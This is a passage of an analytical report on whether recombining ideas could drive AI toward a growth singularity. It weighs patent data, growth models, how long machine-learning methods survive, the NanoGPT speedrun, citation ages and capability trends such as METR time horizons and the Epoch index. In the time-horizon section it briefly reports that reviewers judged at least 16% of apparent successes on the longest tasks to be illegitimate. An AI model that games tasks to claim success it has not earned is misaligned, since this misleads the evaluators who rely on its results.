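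The total number of US patents grew by 1.8% a year between 1980 and 1999. Growth then accelerated. Patent numbers in a US patent office (USPTO) notice imply that it averaged 2.7% a year from then until the end of 2014, and 3.3% a year over the next four years. The fitted curve implied a 42% rise in the total over those last four years, but the actual rise was 14%. Continuing the curve from the actual total at the start of 2019 would have required 28 million new patents in 2025 alone.

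The U.S. patent office issued about 325,800 utility patents in 2025, almost the same number as in 2024, according to Crouch (2025) in *The Surprising Headline of 2025*. Utility patents cover inventions, not designs. Crouch describes a plateau since 2021. Digital Science's *U.S. Patent Applications Decrease Dramatically One Year After Reaching Record High* (2026) puts the 2025 count slightly lower, at 323,272, which is 3% below the 333,530 that IFI CLAIMS's *2019 Trends & Insights* reports for 2019.

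If the number of patents granted each year is constant, the total grows linearly, as displacement would predict. But the number of grants also depends on how many applications the USPTO can examine. It had 776,995 unexamined applications in April 2026, down from 837,928 in January 2025 (USPTO 2026). In its fiscal 2027 budget, the USPTO projects that applicants in 2031 will wait an average of 12.7 months for a first decision if it hires more examiners, and 22.4 months if it doesn't. A plateau in grants could therefore reflect a shortage of examiners rather than inventions.

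Applications avoid that problem, but their trend is mixed. US applications fell 9% in 2025, according to Digital Science, while the patent office expects new filings to grow 2% in fiscal 2027. Worldwide, inventors filed a record 3.9 million applications in 2025, according to WIPO (2026), the UN's intellectual property agency. That was up 6% from 2024, the fastest growth in nearly a decade. Global filings are clearly not constant, but growth of 6% a year is far below what a singularity in 2027 would require.

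In the 2016 article, Solé and colleagues left out the fit and the date, and wrote that they did not intend the model to reproduce the patent record. Their results on exponential and power-law ageing are the same in both versions. Those results undermine the forecast, because exponential ageing produces an early curve that looks as if it is heading for a singularity, so a good fit to that part of the curve can't rule out a linear ending.

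### From the number of ideas to capability

Newer ideas usually displace older ones because they are better. Displacement looks bad for progress if we only count ideas, because it holds the flow of new ones constant and the count ignores their improvement in quality.

The economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt put this improvement at the centre of their 1992 model of growth through creative destruction, which belongs to a family known as quality-ladder models. Each innovation is a better version of an existing product and drives the previous version out of use. It also multiplies quality by a fixed factor. If that factor is s, quality after n innovations is

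q = q₀ · s^n

where q₀ is the starting quality. If innovations arrive at an average rate of v per period, quality grows at an average rate of v · ln s. In the displacement example, one idea arrives per period. If each improves performance by 1%, performance grows by 1% per period and doubles about every 70 periods, although people never have more than 100 usable ideas. Linear growth in the number of ideas gives exponential growth in capability.

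A displaced idea still contributes to later progress without being recombined, because each innovator improves on the best existing version. Growth on a quality ladder can therefore continue without a growing stock of ideas, which explosive growth through recombination requires.

On this kind of ladder, any lasting rise in the flow of ideas makes capability grow faster than exponentially. With power-law ageing at γ = 0.75, for example, the number of ideas grows only with the square of time, which is slower than exponential. But the flow of new ideas rises steadily, so the percentage growth rate of capability does too. There is no singularity, because the growth rate is finite at every date.

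These results depend on the strong assumption that each idea brings the same percentage improvement. If ideas are random draws, this holds only when their distribution has a Pareto tail. With an exponential tail, a steady flow of improvements gives linear progress, and progress is slower still if improvements shrink further as a technology matures.

The ladder also needs a steady supply of improvements. In Aghion and Howitt's model, the rate at which innovations arrive depends on how many people do research, not on how many ideas already exist. A constant number of researchers produces steady growth, and a larger number produces faster growth. That prediction fits poorly with the record Kortum set out to explain, in which American research employment rose sixfold without faster productivity growth.

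Displacement can also weaken the incentive to do research. An innovator profits only until the next innovation arrives, so if companies expect research to speed up, they have less to gain from an innovation today. This effect works through profits and doesn't depend on the stock of ideas. It would matter less for research funded by governments or universities, which don't rely on profits from the result.

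The table summarizes the cases. It assumes that ideas combine in pairs and that testing them takes no research effort, so in practice limited research capacity could slow any of the explosive cases. The last column also assumes that each new idea improves capability by the same percentage.

| What happens to old ideas | Number of ideas ever made | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| All stay usable | Explodes | Explodes |
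| Fixed chance of dropping out per period, stock above critical mass | Explodes, but later | Explodes, but later |
| Fixed chance of dropping out per period, stock below critical mass | Levels off as the usable stock dies out | Levels off |
| Only the newest tenth stay usable | Explodes, but 100 times later | Explodes, but 100 times later |
| Only a fixed number stay usable, or weights fade exponentially with each newer idea | Super-exponential at first, then linear | Super-exponential at first, then exponential |
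| Weights fade as a power law, γ below ½ | Explodes | Explodes |
| Weights fade as a power law, γ equal to ½ | Exponential | Super-exponential, without a singularity |
| Weights fade as a power law, γ between ½ and 1 | Faster than linear, slower than exponential | Super-exponential, without a singularity |

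## Whether machine-learning methods are replaced or reused

Better machine-learning methods regularly replace older ones, but researchers still know the older methods and often reuse them as parts of new ones. So although this replacement resembles the kind that prevents explosive growth, the field's history is better described by gradual obsolescence than by a fixed limit on usable ideas.

### Methods that gave way

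Until 2012, the best systems for recognising objects in photographs mostly relied on features that people designed by hand. One such method, SIFT (1999), described a small patch of an image by the directions in which its brightness changed. A support vector machine, a classifier from the early 1990s, then separated the categories by finding the boundary with the widest gap on either side. In the 2012 ImageNet contest, a neural network called AlexNet learned its own features instead. Given five guesses per picture, it missed the right answer 15.3% of the time, against 26.2% for the runner-up. Within a few years, nearly every serious entrant used neural networks.

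Language processing went through two such changes. N-gram models, which predict the next word from counts of short word sequences, go back to Claude Shannon's work in 1948 and were still standard around 2010. Recurrent neural networks, which read a text one word at a time and keep a running summary of it, then replaced them. The most successful kind was the long short-term memory network (LSTM), introduced in 1997. After 2017, transformers replaced LSTMs in most language systems.

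In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argues that general methods that exploit computation have ended up far ahead over 70 years of AI research because computation keeps getting exponentially cheaper. Building human knowledge into a system helps in the short term, but much more computing power becomes available soon after a typical research project ends. He concludes that "building in how we think we think" eventually fails (reprinted in *Building-in how we think we think*, 2019).

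Some evidence beyond the famous examples supports this. Wikipedia's *Bitter lesson* describes a study of twenty years of papers from CVPR, a leading computer-vision conference, which found that the field had closely followed Sutton's principles. It also describes a study of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) in which general techniques for stabilising training did much better than techniques designed for reinforcement learning.

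In *A Better Lesson*, a reply to Sutton, the roboticist Brooks sums up Sutton's claim as being that more computation and less built-in knowledge have always won. "Always" would be too strong, because AlexNet was a convolutional network, a design with the built-in assumption that an object looks much the same wherever it appears in the picture. Sutton's argument also covers only some ideas. If it is right, hand-designed knowledge about images or grammar will become obsolete, but general methods of search and learning will last.

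Researchers were already training convolutional networks in 1989, before support vector machines or SIFT existed. In 2012 these networks displaced the newer methods, because faster chips and a much larger collection of labelled photographs had made them practical. In a growth model where only the newest ideas stay usable, convolutional networks might have dropped out long before then.

### How old the parts of a language model are

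Diehl's *Attention Wasn't All We Needed* lists fourteen techniques that developers have added to the transformer or commonly use with it. The table gives the dates of early publications on some of these techniques and on more basic parts. Several parts arguably originated even earlier.

| Part | What it does | Early form | Later form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | Works out how each weight in the network affects the error | 1970, popular for neural networks from 1986 | Essentially the same |
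| Optimiser | Uses that information to adjust the weights | Stochastic gradient descent, 1951 | AdamW, 2017; Muon, 2024 |
| Mixture of experts | Sends each piece of text to a few of many subnetworks | 1991 | Sparse version for large networks, 2017 |
| Tokeniser | Splits text into pieces | Byte-pair encoding, 1994, for compressing data | Adapted to language, 2015 |
| Attention | Weighs how much other words matter | 2014 | Grouped-query attention, 2023 |
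| Residual connections | Let signals skip layers | 2015 | Essentially the same |
| Normalisation | Keeps numbers in a workable range | Layer normalisation, 2016 | RMSNorm, 2019 |
| Position encoding | Represents the order of words | Sinusoidal encoding, 2017 | Rotary embeddings, 2021 |

Most of these jobs have lasted longer than any one method of doing them. Rotary embeddings replaced earlier position encodings, and RMSNorm replaced layer normalisation, but models still need to represent word order and keep their numbers in range. New methods mostly replace older ones that do the same job, so a new optimiser doesn't make attention obsolete.

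The table can't be used to estimate how often methods become obsolete, because it includes only parts that survived. Suppose each method had a 10% chance of dropping out every year. About one in seventy would still last 40 years, so a field that had produced thousands of methods would still have many old ones. A fair test has to follow a set of methods forward in time, including the ones that drop out.

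### Ideas that came back

Recurrence is the clearest case of an old method returning. Standard attention compares each word with every earlier word, so the computation grows with the square of the text's length. A recurrent network avoids this by carrying forward a fixed-size summary of the earlier text. State-space models, which engineers have used in control theory since about 1960, do the same with an updating rule that modern chips can run efficiently. Mamba, a language model of this type, appeared in late 2023.

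Developers then mixed the two approaches. In IBM's Granite 4.0, from October 2025, some models have nine Mamba layers for every attention layer. In Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, from September 2025, three-quarters of the layers use a recurrent design called Gated DeltaNet, and Alibaba kept this mixture in Qwen3.5 in 2026. Gated DeltaNet builds on the delta rule, which Bernard Widrow and Ted Hoff published in 1960. LSTMs themselves did not return, but these mixed models combine the LSTM's central idea with the attention that had displaced it.

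N-grams have made a smaller comeback. *New Record* (ClassicLarry, 2026) describes a small language model modified to look up a learned entry for each pair of neighbouring tokens, the pieces into which a model splits text. The change saved about five seconds in a training run that lasted less than two minutes. Nobody would now use n-gram counts alone as a serious language model, but n-grams are still useful as a component of one.

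N-grams and recurrence lost their main use years before people combined them with newer methods. An idea can therefore look obsolete because few successful products use it, yet still be useful in new combinations.

### A dated record of small changes

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, makes it possible to track methods after they are introduced. Contestants try to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as quickly as possible on eight graphics processors (GPUs). Each record normally builds on the code of the previous one. The contest's code repository, *Modded-NanoGPT*, lists 41 records between May 2024 and October 2025, a period in which the time fell from 45 minutes to about 2 minutes 20 seconds.

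By January 2025, the log contained about fourteen distinct changes to the design of the network or its optimiser, not counting tuning, numerical precision and faster code. The repository also lists the main techniques in use in October 2025, so we can check which of those changes were still in use.

| Outcome by October 2025 | Changes made by January 2025 |
|---|---|
| Still listed (11) | Rotary embeddings; squared ReLU activation; zero initialisation; QK-norm; separate input and output embeddings; skip connections from the embedding; U-net skip connections; limits on output scores; gradually widening attention; value embeddings; alternating long and short attention |
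| Still listed, but with its main calculation replaced (1) | Muon optimiser |
| Replaced (1) | FlexAttention, by Flash Attention 3 |
| No longer listed (1) | Skip connections between attention values |

Twelve of the fourteen lasted at least nine months of intense competition. Even the one that disappeared from the list seems to have influenced another method, because the list cites a paper on this kind of connection as the inspiration for value embeddings. Other people might divide the changes differently, but it would be hard to find a high rate of loss in this log.

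Explicit replacements are fairly rare. Of the 40 records after the starting point, four mainly swap one component for another. In the quickest case, a contestant sped up a method for sharing calculations between processors on 24 May 2025, and another contestant replaced the method six days later. Three records involve dropping a layer, and in each case the layer came from the original network rather than from an earlier contestant.

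Replacements also account for a minority of the time saved. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* gives rough estimates for sixteen changes in 2025, which add up to about 28 seconds. Switching to Flash Attention 3, replacing Muon's main calculation and dropping one layer together saved 5.5 of those seconds. Most of the rest came from additions and adjustments.

The optimiser Muon shows how an idea can be neglected, reused and replaced within one project. An optimiser decides how to change a network's weights after each batch of text. Muon first evens out the proposed change so that a few directions don't dominate it. The exact calculation would have been too slow, so Muon's inventors used an approximation that goes back to a 1933 paper by the mathematician Günther Schulz. Jeremy Bernstein and Laker Newhouse had suggested this approximation in 2024 for an earlier optimiser.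 Muon entered the log in October 2024, and a newer approximation, called Polar Express, replaced Schulz's in September 2025. The last record in the log still used a variant of Muon.

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, followed the contest through 77 records to March 2026, when the run took 1.43 minutes. It used an AI system to help sort the records by the source of their main idea. Ideas imported directly from papers or software libraries sped up training by a factor of 6.7, adapted ideas by a factor of 3.0, and ideas invented during the contest by a factor of 1.6. These factors multiply to roughly the total speed-up of 31. On a logarithmic scale, which gives each doubling equal weight, imports and adaptations account for about 86% of the progress.

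Imports dominated at first because the starting code was behind the state of the art. Only one of the first 20 records was an invention, compared with a third of the later ones. But the contest also shows how much of a project's progress can come from other people's existing ideas. The recombination models draw new ideas from the stock inside the system, whereas the speedrun drew on a much larger stock outside it. We therefore can't tell from its acceleration or slowdown how strongly its own ideas fed back on one another.

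Other projects have also adopted ideas from the speedrun. METR notes that the developers of GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2, two large language models, adopted Muon. Willison (2026) quotes a report that many recent improvements to nanochat, a project for training language models cheaply, came from the speedrun. Contestants also scaled up the small model's code for a second contest with a larger model. This one step cut the training time in that contest from 5.8 hours to 29 minutes, almost twelvefold.

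A change can survive in the code without being useful, because contestants start from the latest record and a component stays unless somebody tests the code without it. According to METR, an AI agent discovered that the compiled program had been ignoring one of the attention settings, and people hadn't noticed for months. The log also omits failed attempts, so we can use it to measure how long successful changes last, but not what share of combinations succeed.

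### Family trees of models

Developers reuse whole trained models as well as ideas. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traced family relationships among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a site where people share models. A developer can derive one model from another by training it further on new data (fine-tuning), compressing it, adding a small adapter, or merging it with another model.

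Fine-tuning is a weak example of recombination because it modifies a single parent model instead of combining several. Merging is closer to the theory, but Laufer and colleagues leave merges out of their main analysis of inheritance. *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* (2026) uses the same collection and counts about 3.02 million parent-child links. That is more than one per model, which could mean that many models have several parents or that some pairs have more than one recorded link.

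Most models in a family may never have descendants. In one IBM family of 147 models, the original had 18 direct descendants, and only two of those had descendants of their own. This fits Arthur's point that most technologies never become building blocks. The ten largest families grew along S-curves, rising quickly and then levelling off. This pattern could arise because developers moved to newer base models or because few interested users were left.

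Laufer and colleagues also found that two models fine-tuned from the same parent tend to resemble each other more than they resemble the parent. But they compared the models' descriptions, including licences, languages and tasks. Two models could have very different descriptions and nearly identical networks, so the result is weak evidence of how long technical ideas last.

### What the age of references shows

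Citations offer a much larger sample. *Is there really a Citation Age Bias in NLP?* (Nguyen and Eger, 2024) covers about 300,000 papers from 2013 to 2022 in 15 fields. The average age of a reference fell from 10.9 years to 6.2 in language processing, from 9.5 to 5.9 in computer vision, and from 10.9 to 7.6 in machine learning. It rose from 10.3 to 13.7 in one branch of particle physics, and from 13.0 to 14.2 in research on data structures and algorithms. The decline in AI had mostly stopped by the end of the period, and the average rose slightly in all three AI fields between 2021 and 2022.

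Some researchers see the decline as a failure to remember good work. *Forgotten Knowledge* (2023), a study of 71,500 language-processing papers, uses the term "citational amnesia" for not citing enough good, relevant past work. According to Nguyen and Eger, the study found that more than 60% of citations go to papers from the previous five years. But the study acknowledges that citation data can't directly measure amnesia, because deciding which old papers are good and relevant takes expert judgement.

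Growth in the number of papers can make references younger even if nobody forgets the old ones. *Science of science* (2022) traces the distinction between real and apparent obsolescence to a 1970 paper by Line. Suppose authors chose references at random from everything ever published. If the literature had always grown by 5% a year, the average reference would be about 20 years old. With constant growth of 47% a year, it would be about 2.6 years old, because most papers would be recent. In Nguyen and Eger's data, the number of language-processing papers rose 32-fold in nine years, or about 47% a year.

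The same figures allow a rough test of whether newer papers displace older ones. The yearly flow of papers rose 32-fold, but the average age of references fell by less than half. If a fixed number of newer papers made an old one obsolete, that age would eventually fall about 32-fold, to roughly four months. In 2013, at most about 2,400 language-processing papers in this collection were newer than a reference of average age. In 2022, roughly ten times as many were.

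That growth is partly due to the study counting papers on a preprint server that more researchers began to use during those years. But even if the true flow of papers had risen only fivefold, a fixed limit would have cut the average age to about two years. Researchers in the field evidently kept citing work even after far more new papers had followed it.

Older evidence from other sciences looks more like displacement. *Attention decay in science* (Della Briotta Parolo, Pan and colleagues, 2015) followed papers in medicine, molecular biology, chemistry and physics. Citations to a typical paper peak two to seven years after publication and then decline, and the decline has become faster over the decades. But the half-life of citations stayed roughly constant when measured by the number of papers published in the field instead of in years. That is what we would expect if new papers push old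 ones out.

An exponential curve fitted the decline in citations to most papers better than a power law, which has a longer tail, though the share of papers better fitted by a power law has been growing. Both curves include a constant final level, since citations to many older papers settle at a low rate instead of disappearing. If that constant were a permanent weight in new combinations, the usable stock of ideas would eventually grow in proportion to the total number, and recombination could still lead to explosive growth. However, the number of citing papers was growing exponentially, so a paper that receives the same few citations every year gets a shrinking share of the field's attention.

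In computer science, *The Aging Effect in Evolving Scientific Citation Networks* (2021) measures the yearly growth in the logarithm of a paper's citations. It fits an exponential decay in which the part of this growth above a constant level falls by about 54% a year. This does not necessarily mean that papers become obsolete quickly. If the citation counts are running totals, the measure falls even for a paper that gains the same number of citations every year.

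None of these studies can detect an idea that people use without citing it. The speedrun repository's reference list, for example, includes Schulz's 1933 paper but no paper on backpropagation, which every run depends on. Researchers stop crediting a method once it is in every textbook and software library, so the most successful ideas can look the most forgotten. Citations can also overstate how much old work is reused, because researchers often cite it for historical background without using it.

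### Which kind of obsolescence fits

Obsolescence by displacement, where a method lasts until a better one appears, fits the history of machine learning better than a fixed chance of falling out of use each year. N-gram models were in use for decades, then lost their main role within a few years when neural networks became better. Residual connections have lasted because nobody has found a clearly better way to do their job.

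But the simplest version of displacement, in which people can combine only a fixed number of the newest ideas, fits the history of machine learning badly too. Convolutional networks overtook newer methods, recurrence came back after most developers had abandoned it, and a calculation from 1933 helped produce one of the best optimisers of 2024. Researchers select old ideas that suit a problem, so an idea's chance of reuse doesn't depend only on how many newer ones exist.

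Machine learning probably best fits a model in which new methods replace old ones at each task, and people slowly reuse the replaced methods less often. If that decline follows a power law, the outcome depends on whether the usable stock of methods grows faster than the square root of the total. The citation figures for language processing would suggest that it does. The number of papers newer than a typical reference grew about tenfold while the field grew up to 32-fold, and the square root of 32 is less than six. Explosive growth would therefore remain possible.

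This is only a rough indication, because citing a paper isn't the same as combining its ideas with others, and the estimate covers nine unusual years in one field. A few well-known revivals can't establish the rate either, because nobody has counted the thousands of methods that never came back. The evidence is enough to reject a small fixed limit on usable ideas, but not to show which side of the threshold machine learning is on. Even above the threshold, an explosion would also require enough research capacity to test the combinations.

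### Many small ideas or a few large replacements

Counting surviving methods gives every idea equal weight, but some have improved capability far more than others. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that much of software progress might come from better data and a handful of changes that become more valuable as models grow, rather than from the steady series of new algorithms people have usually pictured.

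Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this with experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They started from an estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues that, between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms had cut the computation needed to train a language model to a given level of performance by a factor of 22,000.

They first trained small transformers with one component changed at a time, and measured how much more computation each version needed to reach the same accuracy. Most changes made less than a twofold difference. Together, the improvements they tested, including the move from LSTMs to transformers, made training 7.9 times as efficient, whereas multiplying the individual gains would have given 21.7. Estimates from other research for mixtures of experts, data and tokenisers bring the total to about 76, still far below 22,000.

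The missing factor seems to depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers in a range of sizes, up to about 29 million parameters, and found that the transformer's advantage grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Undoing four of the transformer's later improvements barely changed how it scaled, so those improvements reduced the computation needed by about the same factor at every size.

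Extending these trends to the training budgets of 2023 gives a total gain of about 3,360:

- **352 times** from replacing LSTMs with early transformers.
- **3.7 times** from replacing one rule for dividing computation between model size and data (the "Kaplan" rule of 2020) with a better one (the "Chinchilla" rule of 2022).
- **2.6 times** from everything else they included.

On a logarithmic scale, the first replacement accounts for 72% of the gain in training efficiency and the first two together for 88%. These figures are uncertain because they extrapolate from tiny models to much larger training budgets, and because researchers have spent far more effort learning to scale transformers than LSTMs. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference in scaling by 25% in either direction, these two replacements still accounted for most of the gain.

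Recombination still matters, since the transformer was itself a combination of earlier ideas. The experiment measured the gain from the whole design and can't show how much each part contributed. It does show that some combinations contribute far more than others. The few other changes that Gundlach and colleagues included gave a combined factor of less than ten, compared with 352 for the transformer, so a count of useful ideas is a poor guide to capability.

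The transformer's advantage looked modest at small scale, which suggests that testing a combination properly can be expensive. A researcher who could afford only small experiments might have underestimated the transformer, or rejected another design that is better only in large models. As computing power gets cheaper, it makes sense to retry some combinations that failed before. This partly supports the TAP equation's assumption that a failed combination can succeed later.

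Results since the transformer's arrival are consistent with most new methods bringing small gains. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined each of seven published model recipes from 2019 to 2025 with each of seven collections of training text. On a set of fairly easy tests, the newest recipe was 3.7 times as efficient as the oldest, while the newest data was 12 times as efficient as the oldest. Their models were small, and they note that many recipe improvements matter mainly by making very large training runs possible.

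*Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, a post by a co-author of the Gundlach study, is more sceptical about gains from data quality. It argues that part of the apparent gain comes from using data better, for example by training once on a large collection instead of many times on a small one, and estimates the gain from quality alone at perhaps two- to fourfold. The post also finds that most speedrun records bring modest improvements, with no clear sign that these improvements become more valuable in larger models.

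Patel and Han describe the gains from recipes and data as mostly independent, because adding the two effects explains 88% of the variation in test scores. But the efficiency gains don't multiply. Multiplying the separate factors of 3.7 and 12 would give 44, while the yearly rate they report for both changes together implies only about 15 over the six years. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar shortfall, 7.9 instead of 21.7. Improvements often fix some of the same problems, so having more ideas to combine raises capability by less than their separate benefits suggest.

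The old method chosen for comparison can determine whether there seems to be any progress. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever-larger mixture-of-experts transformers. The efficiency advantage of these models over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year as training budgets rise, but their advantage over ordinary transformers stays at a factor of two. The first comparison gives exponential algorithmic progress and the second gives none, although both evaluate the same mixture-of-experts models and nobody has invented anything new.

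## Whether AI capability has grown faster than exponentially

AI capability has grown faster since 2024 than before on most measures that could reveal a change. But a single shift from one steady rate to a faster one fits the data at least as well as continuous acceleration does, and only continuous acceleration would lead to a singularity.

To tell whether growth is super-exponential, we need a measure without a ceiling whose doubling time we can track to see if it keeps shrinking. If capability doubles every seven months for several years and then every four months for several more, its growth is exponential in each period. On a logarithmic scale, where every doubling has the same height, that history is a straight line with one bend, while super-exponential growth curves upward throughout.

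### Why percentage scores can't decide it

The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for its model Claude Fable 5.2. The score rose 16.5-fold in about a year, doubling roughly every three months. That pace can't continue for long, because the score would reach 83% in February 2027 and exceed 100% by May.

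Percentage scores can also speed up or slow down while the underlying trend stays the same. Suppose an agent starts at 2.5% and its odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) double every quarter. Its score then rises to 5%, 9%, 17%, 29%, 45%, 62%, 77% and 87%. The early scores look exponential, the middle ones look linear, and the last ones suggest that the field is running out of ideas, although the odds doubled every time. Two scores a year apart can't show a change of pace on any scale, because a straight line and a curve can both pass through two points.

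### Task time horizons

METR, the evaluation organisation that followed the NanoGPT speedrun, uses a measure with no built-in ceiling. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR first estimates how long each task takes a human expert. It then fits a curve for each AI system, showing how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The system's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. The horizon measures difficulty by the time an expert would need, so an AI with a two-hour horizon usually finishes two-hour tasks much faster than that.

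The curve, which METR (2026) gives in an equivalent form, is

chance of success = 1/[1 + (t/h)^β]

where t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls with length. The 80% horizon is h divided by 4^(1/β), so it is a quarter of the 50% horizon if β is 1. METR finds very similar trends at both levels, so the choice of threshold makes little difference to the doubling time.

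The choice of tasks matters more. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228 and recalculated the trend. The table gives doubling times in days, with 95% intervals where METR reports them.

| Models released | Original tasks | Enlarged set |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 onward | 196 (162–223) | 196, using old estimates for the earliest models |
| 2023 onward | 165 (129–211) | 131 (107–161) |
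| 2024 onward | 109 | 89 |

Doubling times are shorter in the later periods on both sets of tasks, which is consistent with either continuous acceleration or a single change of pace. But part of the speed-up in the right-hand column comes from the new tasks, which lowered the estimated horizon of the original GPT-4 from 5.4 minutes to 3.5 and raised that of GPT-5 from 138 minutes to 214. These revisions alone shorten the average doubling time between the two models from 187 days to 148.

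Doubling times over a year or two also depend heavily on how people calculate them. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. These figures are hard to reconcile with METR's 109 days for the whole period from 2024 onward, though on their own they look like smooth acceleration.

The most recent measurements matter most for detecting a curve, but they are also the least certain. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, had a horizon of about five hours. Its successor, Opus 4.6, came out two and a half months later. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. That range is consistent with anything from almost no progress between the two models to a horizon that doubled every 20 days. The two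 estimates share most of their tasks, so some of the error probably cancels out. Still, METR had measured human times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and it now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* also reports that METR's reviewers judged at least 16% of the apparent successes on the longest tasks to be illegitimate.

For models up to March 2025, METR found that an exponential curve fitted much better than a hyperbolic one, which would reach infinity on a particular date. That comparison included only the beginning of the recent speed-up. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) gave an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises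 the result by saying that some capabilities kept improving exponentially, but models performed worse on tasks that call for judgment. For example, when models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of them useful.

### A bend and a curve lead to very different places

We can put METR's data into the growth equation by using the time horizon in place of the number of ideas. The horizon rose about 200-fold between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Opus 4.6 in February 2026. If z were 1, its value when ideas combine freely in pairs, the doubling time would also have fallen 200-fold, from about 178 days to less than one, but it has not fallen nearly that far.

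Suppose instead that the doubling time halved smoothly over those three years, from 178 days to 89. Then z is only about 0.13, and each doubling takes about 9% less time than the last. Any z above zero eventually leads to a singularity, and this one would come less than three years after Opus 4.6. If the doubling time has settled at 89 days, growth is still exponential, and the horizon on that same date would be about 26,000 hours, or 13 years of full-time work.

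Even an infinite horizon could arise while an AI's abilities improve steadily. People also fail more often on longer tasks, so one could define the horizon as the length beyond which humans are more reliable than the AI. If the AI starts out ahead and its success rate falls no faster with length than the human rate, humans never overtake it and the horizon is infinite. The discussion of *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* includes an argument of this kind for a "finite-time blowup". The infinity would result from dividing by a difference that has shrunk to zero.

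### Epoch AI's capability index

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many tests into one number. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates test difficulty and model ability together, so it can compare models that took different tests. The scale has no natural zero, so a model at 160 is not twice as capable as one at 80. But under the usual form of this method, each extra point multiplies a model's odds of answering a given question correctly by the same factor. Steady growth in points therefore means exponential growth in the odds, and faster-than-exponential growth would appear as a rising number of points per year.

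Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve, including a straight line, a line with a bend, an exponential and a hyperbola, to this index and three other measures: METR's time horizons on a logarithmic scale, an index of mathematics tests, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. It fitted each curve to only the earlier data, checked the curve's predictions for the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated the process. This is a better test than comparing how closely the curves fit all the data, because a flexible curve can fit past data well even if it predicts poorly.

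A single straight line predicted poorly on three of the four measures. The best predictions overall came from two lines, one for ordinary language models and one for reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several smoothly accelerating curves also did well on individual measures, so the test doesn't rule them out. On the fourth measure, WeirdML, a single straight line did best. Recent training may have helped less there because models get only five attempts and no outside tools, but there was also only a year of earlier data from which to detect a change.

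Epoch AI has since extended the index to the end of August 2026. The best score rose by about 14 points a year among reasoning models, compared with 6 among the others. If acceleration were continuous, the rate among reasoning models should also have risen, but it stayed nearly constant. The best score rose by 14.8 points a year from o1-mini in September 2024 to GPT-5 in August 2025, and by 14.9 from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. No model in the data released later that summer beat Fable 5. By the end of August the trend line had reached 165 while the best score was still 162.5, but a gap of that size is well within the normal scatter.

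Scores from the period when both ordinary and reasoning models were being released also suggest that the faster growth came from a change of method rather than a general acceleration. GPT-4.5, an ordinary model that OpenAI released in February 2025, scored 137.6, about two points above the slower line. The reasoning model o1 had scored 142.7 two months earlier. If better ideas had been accelerating everything, ordinary models should have risen well above the slower line too.

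However, an earlier Epoch AI analysis found that the best-fitting single bend was in April 2024 for the index and October 2024 for METR's horizons. The April date is five months before OpenAI released its first reasoning models. Developers also changed several things around the same time, including how much computing power models use when answering, and their effects can't be separated using these trends.

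### Whether the boost is temporary

The faster growth might not last. Reasoning models depend on reinforcement learning, and developers began with very little of it. A method that uses 1% of a training budget can grow a hundredfold before the budget itself has to grow. After that, it can grow only as fast as total computing power. Popst argues for this reason that the acceleration may come from expensive methods that started from very low baselines. *METR Time Horizons* puts the recent pace at tenfold growth a year and predicts that a slower pace will return in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of computing budgets.

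According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic indicated in early 2025 that they couldn't keep expanding reinforcement learning at the same rate for more than one or two years. The index showed no slowdown by June 2026, but the two years were not yet over. Under this explanation, capability would follow an S-shaped curve on top of an exponential one, growing slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. A recombination explosion would not have that final slowdown, so the next year or two of data should distinguish the two explanations better than the last two years of data.

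### A second speed-up at one company

The strongest recent case for continuing acceleration comes from Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data and estimated that its models' scores had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). The scores come from Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's index. Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models reduced the figure to 1.4. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

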